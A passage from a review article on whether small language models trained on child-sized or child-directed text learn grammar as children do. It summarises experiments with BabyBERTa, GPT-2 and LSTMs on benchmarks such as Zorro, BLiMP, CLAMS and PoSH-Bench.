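θᵢ(*t*) = ξᵢ + κᵢ log(*t*/*a*₀) + log *H*

Here ξ is the child's starting efficiency, *a*₀ is a reference age and *H* is a constant for waking hours. The odds that a child says a given word rise in proportion to *t* to the power κ. If κ is 1, each hour of listening counts the same, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds. If κ is greater than 1, later experience counts for more.

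Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five sets of children. At κ = 11, a child's odds of saying a given word almost triple between 20 and 22 months. Hearing more talk cannot account for this. If every word heard counted equally, the total a child had heard would have to grow about 2,000-fold each time the child's age doubled, but in the Denver recordings the number of words heard per day barely changed with age.

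He then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children. For each CDI word, he estimated how steeply the loss fell with training, both within single training runs and across separate models trained on samples of half a million words or more. Both analyses gave κ values around 1. The same word-by-word method again gave high values for the children's data, so the difference between children and models does not come from using two methods.

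The CDI limits what this result shows about learning. Frank used the words children say, which parents report more reliably than the words children understand. Toddlers also get better at pronouncing words, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from speech rather than vocabulary. Memory and attention mature over the same months, while a network's architecture stays fixed throughout training. Frank suggests that children also learn how to learn, for example by using known words to work out new ones, but his data cannot separate that from maturation.

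## Whether child-directed speech teaches models more than other text

Adults tend to talk to small children in short, repetitive sentences with many questions, and psychologists have long suspected that this style of speech, or register, is especially good for learning a language. Raising groups of children on different kinds of language would be unethical, but researchers can run the equivalent experiment on models. They train copies of one network with the same recipe on equal amounts of different text, then give every copy the same tests, so any reliable difference in scores must come from the text. Feng and colleagues call this "controlled rearing".

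Researchers comparing child-directed speech with other text have to decide what counts as an equal amount of each. Sentences in English Wikipedia average about 25 words and those in speech to American children about six, so a Wikipedia corpus has about four times as many words as a child-directed corpus with the same number of sentences. Matching the number of words instead still leaves the vocabularies different. In the 29-million-word samples that Feng and colleagues used, Wikipedia had about 644,000 different words and the family conversations had 74,500.

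### BabyBERTa's five million words

The best-known result in favour of child-directed speech comes from BabyBERTa, a small masked model that Huebner and colleagues trained on 5 million words of speech to American children. They compared it with RoBERTa-base, which has about fifteen times as many weights and was trained on 30 billion words. On Zorro, a grammar test with simple vocabulary, BabyBERTa chose the grammatical sentence in 80.5 per cent of pairs and RoBERTa-base in 81.0 per cent. The model's Hugging Face page, *BabyBERTa 2*, gives 80.3 and 82.6 per cent for a later version of the test.

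BabyBERTa matches RoBERTa-base only when both score whole sentences at once. RoBERTa-base also scored higher on BLiMP, with 85 per cent against 62. Because the models differ in size and training procedure as well as text, comparing them does not show that child-directed speech is good training data. To test that, Huebner and colleagues trained BabyBERTa again on Wikipedia and on Newsela, a collection of news articles that professional editors had rewritten for schoolchildren.

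| Training text | Words per sentence | Zorro | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 6.4 | 77.2 | 61.6 |
| Simplified news | 16.0 | 79.0 | 64.4 |
| Wikipedia | 24.8 | 73.0 | 64.6 |

All three models trained for the same number of steps with the same number of sentences per step, so the Wikipedia model processed several times as many words. The model trained on child-directed speech still beat it by four points on Zorro, but trailed it by three on BLiMP. The model trained on simplified news did better than the child-directed speech model on both tests. A mixture of all three kinds of text did better still, scoring 83.8 on Zorro compared with 78.9 for the same amount of Wikipedia text.

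Huebner and colleagues also tested whether models learn better when they start with child-directed speech. A model trained on child-directed speech and then on news scored 80.3, while one trained in the reverse order scored 74.3. When they replaced the child-directed speech with Wikipedia, the order made no reliable difference. They concluded that early exposure to child-directed speech gives a model a foundation for learning from more advanced text.

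### Five corpora of 29 million words

Feng and colleagues used about six times as much text. They trained GPT-2 (left-to-right) and RoBERTa (masked), each with about 125 million weights, on equal-sized samples from five sources: English CHILDES, the synthetic conversations of TinyDialogues, subtitles, Wikipedia and a blend from the BabyLM competition. They tested the models on Zorro and on word meaning. The word-meaning score is the correlation between people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are, such as "car" and "bus", and the similarity of the model's internal representations of those words.

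| Training text | GPT-2, Zorro | GPT-2, meaning | RoBERTa, Zorro | RoBERTa, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 78.3 | 0.24 | 58.4 | 0.14 |
| TinyDialogues | 78.5 | 0.42 | 78.5 | 0.27 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2 | 0.32 | 60.8 | 0.34 |
| Subtitles | 81.0 | 0.38 | 62.6 | 0.20 |
| BabyLM blend | 82.9 | 0.42 | 59.4 | 0.30 |

GPT-2 learned grammar about as well from child-directed speech as from Wikipedia, but less well than from subtitles or the blended corpus. Child-directed speech gave the worst results on word meaning for both GPT-2 and RoBERTa. TinyDialogues' 20-point lead with RoBERTa is hard to interpret because the model received the short conversations in TinyDialogues one at a time and the other corpora in longer blocks.

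Children hear simpler speech first, so Feng and colleagues tested whether that order helps. They trained GPT-2 on five age blocks of CHILDES, with ten passes through each block before the next. It scored 75.6 per cent on Zorro when it started with the youngest children, 77.6 when it started with the oldest, and 76.9 in random order. These differences are about as large as those between repeated runs. The result is compatible with the benefit that Huebner and colleagues found when they moved from speech to written news, because that is a much bigger change than the one in speech between ages two and five.

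The order of utterances within a conversation mattered a little more. When Feng and colleagues shuffled them, GPT-2's Zorro score fell by one point and RoBERTa's by more than two, and the scores on word meaning fell further. A four-word utterance such as "under the big chair" means little without the question before it. Shuffling made almost no difference to GPT-2 trained on TinyDialogues, where utterances average 13 words.

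### Other languages and a fairer vocabulary

Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to French and German in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*. They trained small GPT-2 and RoBERTa models on either adults' speech to children or the same number of words from Wikipedia. In English, GPT-2 models trained on either kind of text scored 61 per cent on BLiMP, but on Zorro those trained on child-directed speech scored 76 per cent, against 69 per cent for those trained on Wikipedia. The two sets of RoBERTa models scored the same on BLiMP, and those trained on Wikipedia scored one point higher on Zorro.

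In all three languages, models trained on Wikipedia clearly outperformed those trained on child-directed speech on CLAMS, a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects. But many of the words in CLAMS are more common in the Wikipedia corpus. "Author", for instance, occurred 673 times in the English Wikipedia corpus and twice in the child-directed one. Padovani and colleagues therefore built a new test, FIT-CLAMS, from words that occur in both corpora. They sorted these words into ten frequency bands and picked nouns and verbs from across the range. One version of the test is based on word frequencies in speech to children, with words such as "farmer" and "daddy", and the other on frequencies in Wikipedia, with words such as "painter" and "president".

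Another set of pairs keeps the verb the same and changes the subject, as in "the farmer next to the guards arrives" and "the farmers next to the guards arrives". The model passes if it gives "arrives" a higher probability after the singular subject than after the plural one. Using the same verb form in both sentences avoids the problem of a tokeniser splitting one form into more pieces than the other. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the GPT-2 models passed.

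| Test | Training text | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAMS | Speech to children | 60 | 64 | 69 |
| CLAMS | Wikipedia | 71 | 80 | 81 |
| FIT-CLAMS, child-directed words | Speech to children | 63 | 78 | 73 |
| FIT-CLAMS, child-directed words | Wikipedia | 72 | 86 | 83 |
| FIT-CLAMS, Wikipedia words | Speech to children | 63 | 67 | 69 |
| FIT-CLAMS, Wikipedia words | Wikipedia | 75 | 88 | 82 |

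The Wikipedia models were more accurate even on words typical of speech to children, so unfamiliar vocabulary does not explain their better performance on agreement. Padovani and colleagues suggest that a network has to form general rules when its training text is varied, but can rely on memory when the text is repetitive. Consistent with this, word frequency explained less of the behaviour of the more accurate models, but the correlation was weak (−0.34) and not statistically significant. They add that adults often break agreement rules when talking to children, which may also make the rules harder to learn.

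Other work on French suggests the opposite. Binyamin and Sulem (2026), in *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios*, trained models on 2.5 million tokens of either child-directed speech or Wikipedia, in English, French or both. In models trained on one language, child-directed speech improved judgments of grammar, but Wikipedia was consistently better for tasks that depend on meaning. The pattern was the same in BabyBERTa, RoBERTa and LTG-BERT. Training on both languages helped models judge whether one sentence follows from another, especially in French.

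Bastian Bunzeck and colleagues tested this in German by varying the mix of sentence types in the training text. One mix had the proportions of fragments, questions and longer sentences found in speech to children, and the other had those found in Project Gutenberg books. Models trained on the child-directed mix did worse on grammar but moderately better on some tests of individual words, according to the summary in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025). This may be because fragments and short questions present words clearly but give little information about how sentences fit together.

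### Simple text and the hierarchical rule

The strongest evidence for child-directed speech comes from a different kind of test, in which Mueller and Linzen (2023, *How to Plant Trees in LMs*) examined which texts lead a network to prefer rules based on phrase structure. They took a network that reads one text and writes another, and first trained it to restore missing stretches of words in a corpus. They then trained it on 100,000 examples of English statements turned into yes/no questions. In every example, the auxiliary that moved was also the first one in the sentence, so the linear and hierarchical rules produced the same question.

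The test statements contained an extra clause before the main auxiliary, so the two rules gave different answers. After training on 5 million words of speech to children, the best network moved the correct auxiliary in 73 per cent of cases. After 10 million words of Wikipedia, the same network did so in 46 per cent. Child-directed speech gave better results with all eight network shapes tested. Getting above 50 per cent with the other texts took 100 million words of Simple Wikipedia or general web text, or a billion words of ordinary Wikipedia. The choice of text mattered much less on a second task, turning active sentences into passive ones.

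Simple Wikipedia's advantage over ordinary Wikipedia suggests that simple language matters, as well as whether the text is addressed to a child. Mueller and Linzen think that a small vocabulary may help because the same words recur in more contexts, and that short sentences with a clear structure may help too. When they added the 5 million words of child-directed speech to 100 million words of Wikipedia or web text, the scores did not change significantly.

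Mueller and Linzen's results call for caution because they trained each network on each corpus only once and chose when to stop based on the child-directed models' scores. The networks also learned from 100,000 paired examples, a kind of lesson no child receives. About 40 per cent of the sentences in English speech to children are questions, so a network trained on that speech has already seen many examples of how questions begin.

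### Verbs, rephrasings and recorded speech

Child-directed speech might help more with meaning than with grammar. In 2021 Guanghao You and colleagues trained simple models that represent a word by the words around it. In a test of only 32 verbs, the models trained on speech to children were better at telling verbs that describe causing something from verbs that do not. The researchers concluded that this speech lets a learner work out meanings without syntax.

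Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, repeated the comparison with GPT-2 and between 801 and 2,765 verbs per corpus. They trained models on 10 million tokens each of speech to children, conversations between adults, Wikipedia, and the written part of the British National Corpus, which is mostly books and periodicals. They then tested whether the models preferred sentences such as "You can sit out here by me" to versions with an unsuitable verb, such as "You can try out here by me". To find out how much the models relied on word order, they also trained copies on text with the words of each sentence shuffled.

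Models trained on speech to children scored 92.9 per cent with normal text and 13 points lower with shuffled text. The loss was statistically the same for conversations between adults, but 1.2 points larger for Wikipedia and 3.2 points larger for the British National Corpus. The small advantage therefore seems to come from conversation in general. Sentence length could explain much of the advantage, since shuffling a five-word sentence destroys less information than shuffling a twenty-word one.

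Yadavalli, Yadavalli and Tobin (2023), in *SLABERT Talk Pretty One Day*, also compared adult conversation with child-directed speech as training data. Their model trained on adult conversation scored 5.13 points higher on BLiMP than the one trained on English child-directed speech, despite training on about a fifth as much text, and both beat a model trained on Wikipedia. But the comparison was not controlled, because they ran each model once and the child-directed model went through a second stage of training in which most of its weights stayed fixed.

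Other researchers have tested whether repetition is what makes child-directed speech useful. Parents often say the same thing several times in different words, for example "You can put the animals there", followed by "Can you put them there?" Linguists call this a variation set. In experiments, these sets have helped adults learn the sentence structure of an invented language. For the 2024 BabyLM competition, Akari Haga and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write variation sets and mixed them with real speech to children. They made six corpora of 10 million words, in which the share of artificial sets rose from none to all of the text.

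The results depended on how GPT-2 received the sets. When each set formed a single passage, the BLiMP score fell from 60.8 to 57.8 as the share of sets rose from 0% to 100%. When the sentences of a set arrived in successive training steps, the score rose from 60.8 to 61.6. Shuffling the sentences, which should have removed any benefit from presenting them together, usually left the scores about the same or improved them. The sets that GPT-4o-mini wrote consist mostly of full sentences, so they have fewer fragments than real parents' speech.

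Transcripts leave out the exaggerated melody and slow pace of speech to children. In *Learning to Understand Child-directed and Adult-directed Speech*, Gelderloos, Chrupała and Alishahi (2020) trained networks directly on recordings of the same caregivers talking to their children and to an interviewer, with 19,465 training segments of each. The networks had to match each recording with a numerical representation of its meaning, which a separate program had computed from the transcript. They then repeated the experiment with a computer reading the transcripts aloud, which kept the words but removed the differences in tone of voice.

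With the computer voices, the networks trained on speech to children learned faster at first. After four epochs, they picked the right meaning for 61 per cent of the recordings, against 53 per cent for the networks trained on speech to adults. The adult-trained networks later caught up, and they did better on the kind of speech they had not been trained on. They scored 68 per cent on speech to children, while the child-trained networks scored 57 per cent on speech to adults. Natural voices gave the same pattern with lower scores. But the researchers had matched the number of segments, and the adult-directed segments contained twice as many words in total.

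### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from what the tests contain. Zorro has several sets of questions, and questions make up 40 per cent of the sentences in the English child-directed corpus but 0.07 per cent of those in Wikipedia. The table shows the two sets on which each of Padovani and colleagues' 2025 GPT-2 models most outperformed the other.

| Zorro set | Example pair | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
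|---|---|---|---|
| Verb form in questions | Can the husband change / changes? | 91 | 31 |
| "Ever" in questions | Would William ever / William would ever keep the movie? | 65 | 8 |
| Agreement across a phrase | The brother / brothers by the lion is red | 55 | 83 |
| Superlatives | No bird could catch more than / at least six plants | 50 | 70 |

The Wikipedia model's preference for "William would ever" makes sense, because statements use that word order. Without the two sets of questions, the child-directed model's lead on Zorro shrinks from seven points to about two. CLAMS contains only statements, so a model trained on Wikipedia doesn't have this disadvantage there.

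The type of model matters too. In Feng and colleagues' study, the BabyLM blend was the best text for teaching grammar to GPT-2 and the second worst for RoBERTa. Binyamin and Sulem got consistent results from three models, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because all three are masked models.

Tuning can affect scores more than the choice of training text. An ordinary RoBERTa that Huebner and colleagues trained on their 5 million words scored 59 per cent on Zorro, close to the 58 that Feng and colleagues got from CHILDES. Huebner and colleagues raised the score by about 20 points, partly by shrinking the network but mostly by hiding every word the model had to predict, where some had previously been left visible. They chose these settings using held-out speech to children, which may have given that text an advantage over the others. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare.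 Padovani and colleagues tested two released versions of BabyBERTa on Zorro with their own scoring method and got 66 and 68 per cent.

Corpus size may explain why BabyBERTa did better on child-directed speech than on Wikipedia at 5 million words, while GPT-2 did equally well on both at about 25 million. Simple text could help a model learn quickly at first but add little later, as it did in the experiments with recorded speech. But training on Wikipedia already gave better results on agreement at 2 to 4 million words, so corpus size explains at most part of the difference.

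Results on tests of meaning also conflict, because the tests measure different things. Models trained on CHILDES did badly on the word-similarity lists that Feng and colleagues used, which come from research on adults. The verb test drew its sentences from the kind of text each model was trained on, and models trained on child-directed speech did well on it.

### Two readings of a null result

If speech to children teaches models no more than other text once researchers control for vocabulary and tuning, one reading is that it carries no special information about language. Models trained on adult conversation did as well or better in several of these experiments, and children whose families seldom address them directly still learn to talk. On this view, parents simplify their speech to be understood, and any benefit for learning grammar is small.

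Alternatively, children may draw on something in this speech that the models cannot use. A 2024 review by Vera Kempe, Mitsuhiko Ota and Sonja Schaeffler, which Padovani and colleagues cite, found that the evidence of benefits for children is largely confined to a few areas, such as the melody of speech, which transcripts leave out. Infants also pay more attention to speech addressed to them. Gelderloos and colleagues point out that this alone could explain why it helps them, whereas a network processes whatever text it is given. Parents also respond to what a child says and talk about things they are both looking at. Yadavalli and colleagues list both among the features that their text-only models miss.

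Transcripts of child-directed speech may contain information that grammar tests do not measure. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues trained a model on 10 million words of short exchanges between children and caregivers. It scored 56 per cent on BLiMP, a grammar test, against 72 per cent for a baseline model. But it scored 64 per cent at telling a child's real reply from a random one, against 58 per cent for the baseline.

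Feng and colleagues favour a version of the second reading. Because child-directed text gave their models no special advantage, they argue that children's efficiency must come from how they learn, perhaps including how they interact with the people around them. But their experiments compared only text. If children learn faster because they also hear the speaker's voice and see their surroundings, the models' results would be the same, but the children's advantage would come from the data.

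Researchers could separate these possibilities by adding a missing feature to both registers and checking whether speech to children gains more from it. The recorded-speech experiment did this for tone of voice. The early advantage of speech to children was larger with computer voices than with natural ones, so the melody of parents' speech does not seem to have caused it. But the network processed every recording the same way, so the experiment could not detect any benefit from infants listening more closely.

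## Whether small models find the grammatical rules that children find

A good score on BLiMP or Zorro does not show whether a small model generalises as a child does in the cases that the poverty of the stimulus argument is about. The best known case is how yes/no questions are formed.

### Two rules for one question

"The boy who is talking is happy" has two auxiliaries, the first in the relative clause "who is talking" and the second in the main clause. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary to the front, which gives "Is the boy who talking is happy?" The hierarchical rule treats "the boy who is talking" as a single unit, the subject, and moves the auxiliary that follows it, which gives "Is the boy who is talking happy?"

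Simple statements fit both the rule that moves the first auxiliary and the rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary, because they have only one auxiliary to move. Longer sentences don't necessarily distinguish the rules. In "The boy is watching the dog that is sleeping", the first auxiliary is also the main one, so both rules give the right question. The rules give different questions only when the subject contains a clause with its own auxiliary.

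Experimenters often use sentences with two different auxiliaries, such as "The boy who has talked can read". The hierarchical rule then produces a question starting with "can" and the linear rule produces one starting with "has", so the first word shows which rule the model followed.

Linguists disagree about whether children hear enough of the questions that would decide between the possible rules. In 2002 Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz pointed to examples in the *Wall Street Journal*, literature and arguably speech to children. Legate and Yang replied that, at under 0.1 per cent of sentences, such examples were too rare to settle the matter. Yang and colleagues (a different Yang) counted 0.22 per cent, but in a 100-million-word mixture of conversation, subtitles, stories and encyclopedia text. They also set their software to over-count because they wanted to delete every such sentence,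 so their figure does not contradict Legate and Yang's.

In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested which rule children use. They had three- to five-year-olds question a doll of Jabba the Hutt, a *Star Wars* character, in response to prompts such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". Children under about four years and seven months got 38 per cent of the questions right, and older ones got 80 per cent.

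When the children made mistakes, they often added an auxiliary at the front but left both originals in place, as in "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" This fits the hierarchical rule if the child copied the main auxiliary and forgot to remove the original. But the two auxiliaries are identical, so the child could equally have copied the first, following the linear rule. Clear linear errors, such as "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", were very rare. In 2008 Ben Ambridge and colleagues found occasional errors consistent with the linear rule, so children's preference for the hierarchical rule is strong but not perfect.

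### Networks trained on speech to children

*How poor is the stimulus?* tested neural networks on the same choice. Yedetore and colleagues removed the children's own utterances from the North American English part of CHILDES, leaving 9.6 million words, and used 90 per cent of them for training. They trained ten transformers and ten LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word and carries forward a running summary. Neither architecture has phrase structure built in.

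The LSTMs and transformers both predicted speech to children well. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The LSTMs reached a perplexity of 20.05 and the transformers 19.69, against 24.37 for a model based on counts of five-word sequences. Both also did well on much of Zorro.

For the question test, the researchers started from statements such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try". They made six questions from each by putting a copy of either auxiliary at the front and then deleting the first auxiliary, the main auxiliary or neither from the original statement. The table shows how often each of the six versions had the lowest perplexity per word.

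| Auxiliary at the front | Auxiliary removed | Question | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Main (correct) | Did the dog who has seen a boy try? | 12% | 6% |
| Main | First | Did the dog who seen a boy did try? | 14% | 16% |
| Main | Neither | Did the dog who has seen a boy did try? | 14% | 21% |
| First | Main | Has the dog who has seen a boy try? | 39% | 31% |
| First | First (linear rule) | Has the dog who seen a boy did try? | 1% | 1% |
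| First | Neither | Has the dog who has seen a boy did try? | 20% | 25% |

Random guessing among the six candidates would pick the correct question 17 per cent of the time, so both kinds of network did worse than chance. They also hardly ever chose the linear rule's own output. The question they chose most often, "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", keeps the relative clause intact, and its error is noticeable only when a reader connects "has" with "try" at the other end of the sentence. Yedetore and colleagues stress that more than 70 per cent of the choices depended at least partly on word order, but four of the six candidates depend on it, so guessing would give 67 per cent. This test shows that the networks had not learned the hierarchical rule, but it is weak evidence that they had learned the linear one.

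The second test comes closer to what Crain and Nakayama asked of children. The researchers extracted 10,870 yes/no questions from CHILDES, paired each with its statement and trained networks to continue from the statement to the question. On similar pairs held out of training, the networks almost always produced the right first word, and the best transformers got 93 per cent of whole questions exactly right. The researchers then tested statements such as "A boy who is playing can try", in which the main auxiliary, "can", comes second. Both kinds of network began the question with the first auxiliary more often than with the main one.

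First training some networks on the rest of the CHILDES text, before the statement-question pairs, made the LSTMs modestly more likely to follow the hierarchical rule and the transformers less likely. The results also depended on the particular words. With some pairs of auxiliaries, a network usually began the question with the same one wherever it stood in the statement, which follows neither of the rules in the textbook example.

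The networks had less evidence than the children who succeeded. They were trained on 8.5 million words, less than two years of listening at the Denver rate, while a child of four years and seven months has heard about 21 million. Their failure could therefore come from the small corpus, the way they were trained, or their lack of a preference for phrase structure.

### Trees and training objectives

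McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, removed the evidence that would decide between the rules, to see which one a network would adopt on its own. They generated sentences about zebras and yaks from a 75-word vocabulary and trained networks to copy a statement or turn it into a question, depending on an instruction at the end. In training, statements with a relative clause on the subject appeared only with the instruction to copy. The networks then had to turn such statements into questions, and the auxiliary they chose showed which rule they had adopted.

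How often a network chose the main auxiliary depended on details with no obvious connection to grammar. Plain LSTMs chose it 2 per cent of the time, and plain GRUs, another type of recurrent network, chose it 1 per cent of the time. GRUs with one type of attention, a mechanism that lets the network look back at earlier words, chose it 78 per cent of the time. For one design, the score ranged from 17 to 90 per cent across copies that differed only in their random seed.

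A network might choose the main auxiliary for a reason specific to questions, so McCoy and colleagues added another task, changing past tense to present. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should become "swims" to agree with the zebra, but a rule based on the nearest noun gives "swim". Every network that processed sentences word by word overwhelmingly followed the nearest noun, including those that had done well on questions. Only one network preferred the hierarchical rule on both tasks, scoring 99 and 94 per cent. It combined words in the order given by the sentence's correct syntax tree, which the researchers supplied. With incorrect trees, it scored 5 and 7 per cent.

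These networks were trained only to produce the output sentence. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, suspected that this was part of the problem. They trained transformers on the same question data with five objectives. Under the language modelling objective, the network also has to predict every word of the statement before the question.

Language modelling was the only objective that consistently favoured the hierarchical rule across all five tasks. On English questions it averaged about 75 per cent. Changing the network size did not bring any other objective above 60 per cent. Language models that differed only in random seed had widely varying scores, with some reaching 100 per cent and others scoring much lower.

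The preference also came late. The networks mastered the training examples early in their 24 passes through the data but began to apply the hierarchical rule to new sentences only much later. Ahuja and colleagues switched off selected parts of a half-trained transformer that scored 30 per cent and found two smaller networks inside it, one that followed the hierarchical rule perfectly and one that followed the linear rule perfectly. Both remained detectable for most of the rest of training. When the researchers added 10,000 deciding examples to the 100,000 training examples, the linear one did not form.

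Ahuja and colleagues explain the effect by simplicity. A network that has to predict only the first word of a question can use the rule "take the first auxiliary", but one that has to predict every word must also account for agreement and for the clauses inside sentences. A single grammar with phrases may be the shortest way to describe all these patterns. Their calculations with hand-written grammars supported this in most cases. In one case where a linear grammar explained the data better, the transformers failed to generalise hierarchically.

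Yedetore and colleagues' networks also predicted every word, so the training objective cannot explain their failure. Ahuja and colleagues trained theirs on tidy sentences, generated from a phrase-structure grammar and repeated 24 times, whereas Yedetore and colleagues used conversation from CHILDES, in which the average sentence has five words. Phrase structure may be little help to a network when most sentences are that short.

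### Four kinds of rare construction

Yes/no questions are only one case, and researchers had tested the others with different corpora and scoring methods. Yang and colleagues built PoSH-Bench to compare these cases, using 4,500 minimal pairs in nine sets. Three sets cover yes/no questions, three cover islands (phrases from which a question word cannot move), two cover reflexives such as "herself", and one covers "wanna". "He trusted Jack after seeing Mary" is grammatical, but the island rule excludes "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" In the "wanna" case, English speakers can say "Who do you want to laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?"

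The researchers trained GPT-2-style transformers, LSTMs and models that count five-word sequences on 10, 30 and 50 million words, the range of input they estimate for a child up to age five, and on 100 million. Transcribed speech, including subtitles, made up about three-quarters of the words in the three smaller corpora but less than half of those in the largest. As a control, they trained the same models on equal amounts of Wikipedia. They built the test sentences from words that are frequent in both kinds of text. The table shows the transformers' scores, averaged over three seeds, beside those of the original GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of web text.

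| Grammatical / ungrammatical | 10M | 30M | 50M | 100M | Wikipedia 100M | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the man who did read the book leave? / Did the man who read the book will leave? | 61 | 59 | 57 | 58 | 62 | 80 |
| Will the man who the boy did see leave? / Did the man who the boy see will leave? | 55 | 52 | 53 | 48 | 62 | 81 |
| Can the man the boy did see explain? / Did the man the boy see can explain? | 50 | 49 | 53 | 50 | 58 | 75 |
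| Who did he trust after seeing Jack? / Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 70 | 86 | 92 | 94 | 89 | 97 |
| What did the girl see that / whether he likes? | 91 | 90 | 86 | 85 | 86 | 93 |
| What did Ruth who helped the girl like? / What did Ruth who helped like the girl? | 43 | 61 | 51 | 65 | 57 | 95 |
| The boy said the girl likes herself / himself | 59 | 75 | 83 | 91 | 84 | 96 |
| The boy said the girl's dad likes himself / herself | 47 | 40 | 41 | 55 | 37 | 59 |
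| When / Who do you wanna laugh? | 65 | 62 | 75 | 92 | 66 | 44 |

The transformers learned some of these rules from a child-sized corpus. By 50 million words they mostly rejected questions out of "after" and "whether" clauses, and they usually matched a reflexive with the nearer of two people. They did not learn to form yes/no questions. Their average over the three question sets stayed between 52 and 55 per cent at every corpus size. With 100 million words, the five-word count model scored 57.5 per cent and the transformer 51.9.

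Yang and colleagues also trained models on versions of the three smaller corpora without the sentences that directly support the right rule for questions or reflexives. The transformers' average score on questions changed by at most 1.4 points, so the questions supporting the right rule, which Pullum, Scholz, Legate and Yang argued over, made almost no difference to these models at the rate they naturally occur. Scores on islands and "wanna" also stayed above chance, so the models must have learned those from other sentences.

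The Wikipedia control gave mixed results. Models trained on Wikipedia handled "wanna" badly, as expected, since only 0.011 per cent of the sentences in the largest Wikipedia corpus contain the word. On questions, Yang and colleagues' statistical summary favours the child-scale text, but the Wikipedia transformers scored 5 to 9 points higher at every size. This gap means little, because neither group scored far above chance.

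A model can also pass an island minimal pair because something in the bad sentence is unusual, without having a general ban on moving words out of islands. In 2025, Chi-Yun Chang and colleagues used a stricter method to test models trained on 10 to 100 million words of BabyLM text and found that they had not learned the islands formed by "whether" and "after" clauses.

Children's results are only loosely comparable with the models' because they come from tasks where children speak or act out a sentence. In one study, accuracy on islands formed by relative clauses was 55 per cent at ages three to four and 93 per cent at ages four to five. In another, accuracy on reflexives was 58 per cent at about age four and 89 per cent at age six. The transformers averaged 73 per cent on the two reflexive sets after training on 100 million words, more than a child hears by age six.

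### Gaps and fillers

A question such as "What did the student read?" links a filler, "what", to the gap after "read". Linguists see the same relation in "This book, the student read", a pattern called topicalisation that is almost absent from speech to children. If a learner has one general notion of a filler and its gap, learning about questions should help it learn topicalisation.

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, looked for that shared notion inside a GPT-2 model trained on the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus. They used 19 checkpoints, from 1 million to 100 million tokens. At each position in a sentence, the network represents what it has read as a list of numbers, **h**. After "Did the teacher like", it expects an object such as "him", while after "Who did the teacher like" it expects a question mark. The researchers searched for a single direction **a** in this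 space that carries the difference, and changed the first sentence's representation to

**h**′ = **h**₁ + **a** **a**ᵀ(**h**₂ − **h**₁)

where **h**₁ belongs to the sentence without a filler and **h**₂ to the one with it. If the network now expects a question mark, the direction carries the information that a filler is waiting for its gap. The score adds the log of the odds in favour of "him" before the change to the log of the odds in favour of the question mark after it. If the network favoured each by ten to one, the score would be log 100, or about 4.6 in natural logarithms.

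For questions, the score was about 0.8 at 1 million tokens and 3 at 10 million. It passed 8, the level that Desai and Nair treat as strong, only after about 50 million, and reached 10.6 at 100 million. At 100 million tokens, a direction learned from questions also scored 6.2 on topicalisation, and one learned from topicalisation scored 7.8 on questions. The network had therefore formed a partly shared representation of the two constructions. The directions still worked better within one construction than across the two, and better when both sentences were about people or both about things.

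Children show sensitivity to fillers and gaps from about 18 months, when a Denver child has heard some 7 million words. Desai and Nair conclude that the model needs far more language than a child does. The early checkpoints probably exaggerate the difference, though, because the network had seen each part of its text only once by then. A model trained for ten passes on 10 million words would have had more practice on the same amount of text. The method also compares a network's internal workings with infants' listening behaviour, which are very different kinds of evidence.

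Some gaps are harder still. In "Which article did you file without reading?", "article" is the object of both "file" and "reading". Linguists call the gap after "reading" parasitic because it depends on the gap after "file", so "Which article did you file the report without reading?" is ungrammatical. As Bazin and colleagues report, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir tested the CHILDES-trained networks from Yedetore and colleagues' experiments on 8,064 such pairs and on 6,624 pairs with gaps in two clauses joined by "and". The networks scored barely above chance on both.

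Lan and colleagues also retrained networks with extra examples of these constructions, and the networks' scores improved. So the networks can represent such gaps, at least well enough to pass the test, but ordinary text gave them too little evidence. Nativists would expect this, because children don't get the extra examples.

### Where more text does not help

Bazin and colleagues conclude from later work and from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 study of models trained on 1, 10 and 100 million words that much of the learning happens within the first 10 million. Going from 10 million to 100 million words improves BLiMP scores about as much as going from under 5 million to 10 million. They add that extra text does little for constructions on which a model still fails at 10 million.

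PoSH-Bench supports that last claim for yes/no questions and for the reflexive in "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", where a model has to link "himself" to the dad and not the girl. But between 10 and 100 million words, scores rose from 59 to 91 per cent on the rule about the nearer of two people, and from 70 to 94 on questions out of "after" clauses. A score near chance at 10 million words is therefore a poor predictor of a model's score at 100 million. Scores on "whether" clauses fell slightly as the corpora grew.

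Training on far more text does help with questions. GPT-2 averaged 79 per cent on the three question sets, and GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model, chose the right sentence at least 96 per cent of the time when Yang and colleagues asked it which was grammatical. Neither model was trained on anything like a child's input, but their success makes it unlikely that faulty test sentences explain the smaller models' errors.

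Another benchmark, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, directly measures whether a model prefers grammatical rules to surface ones. It trains the model on examples that fit both a surface rule, such as whether "the" comes before "a", and a grammatical one, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", then tests which rule the model has adopted. In the first BabyLM competition, the winning model trained on 100 million words leaned weakly towards the grammatical rules. Most other entries, including the winning model trained on 10 million words, relied on the surface rules.

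### Better learners and richer input

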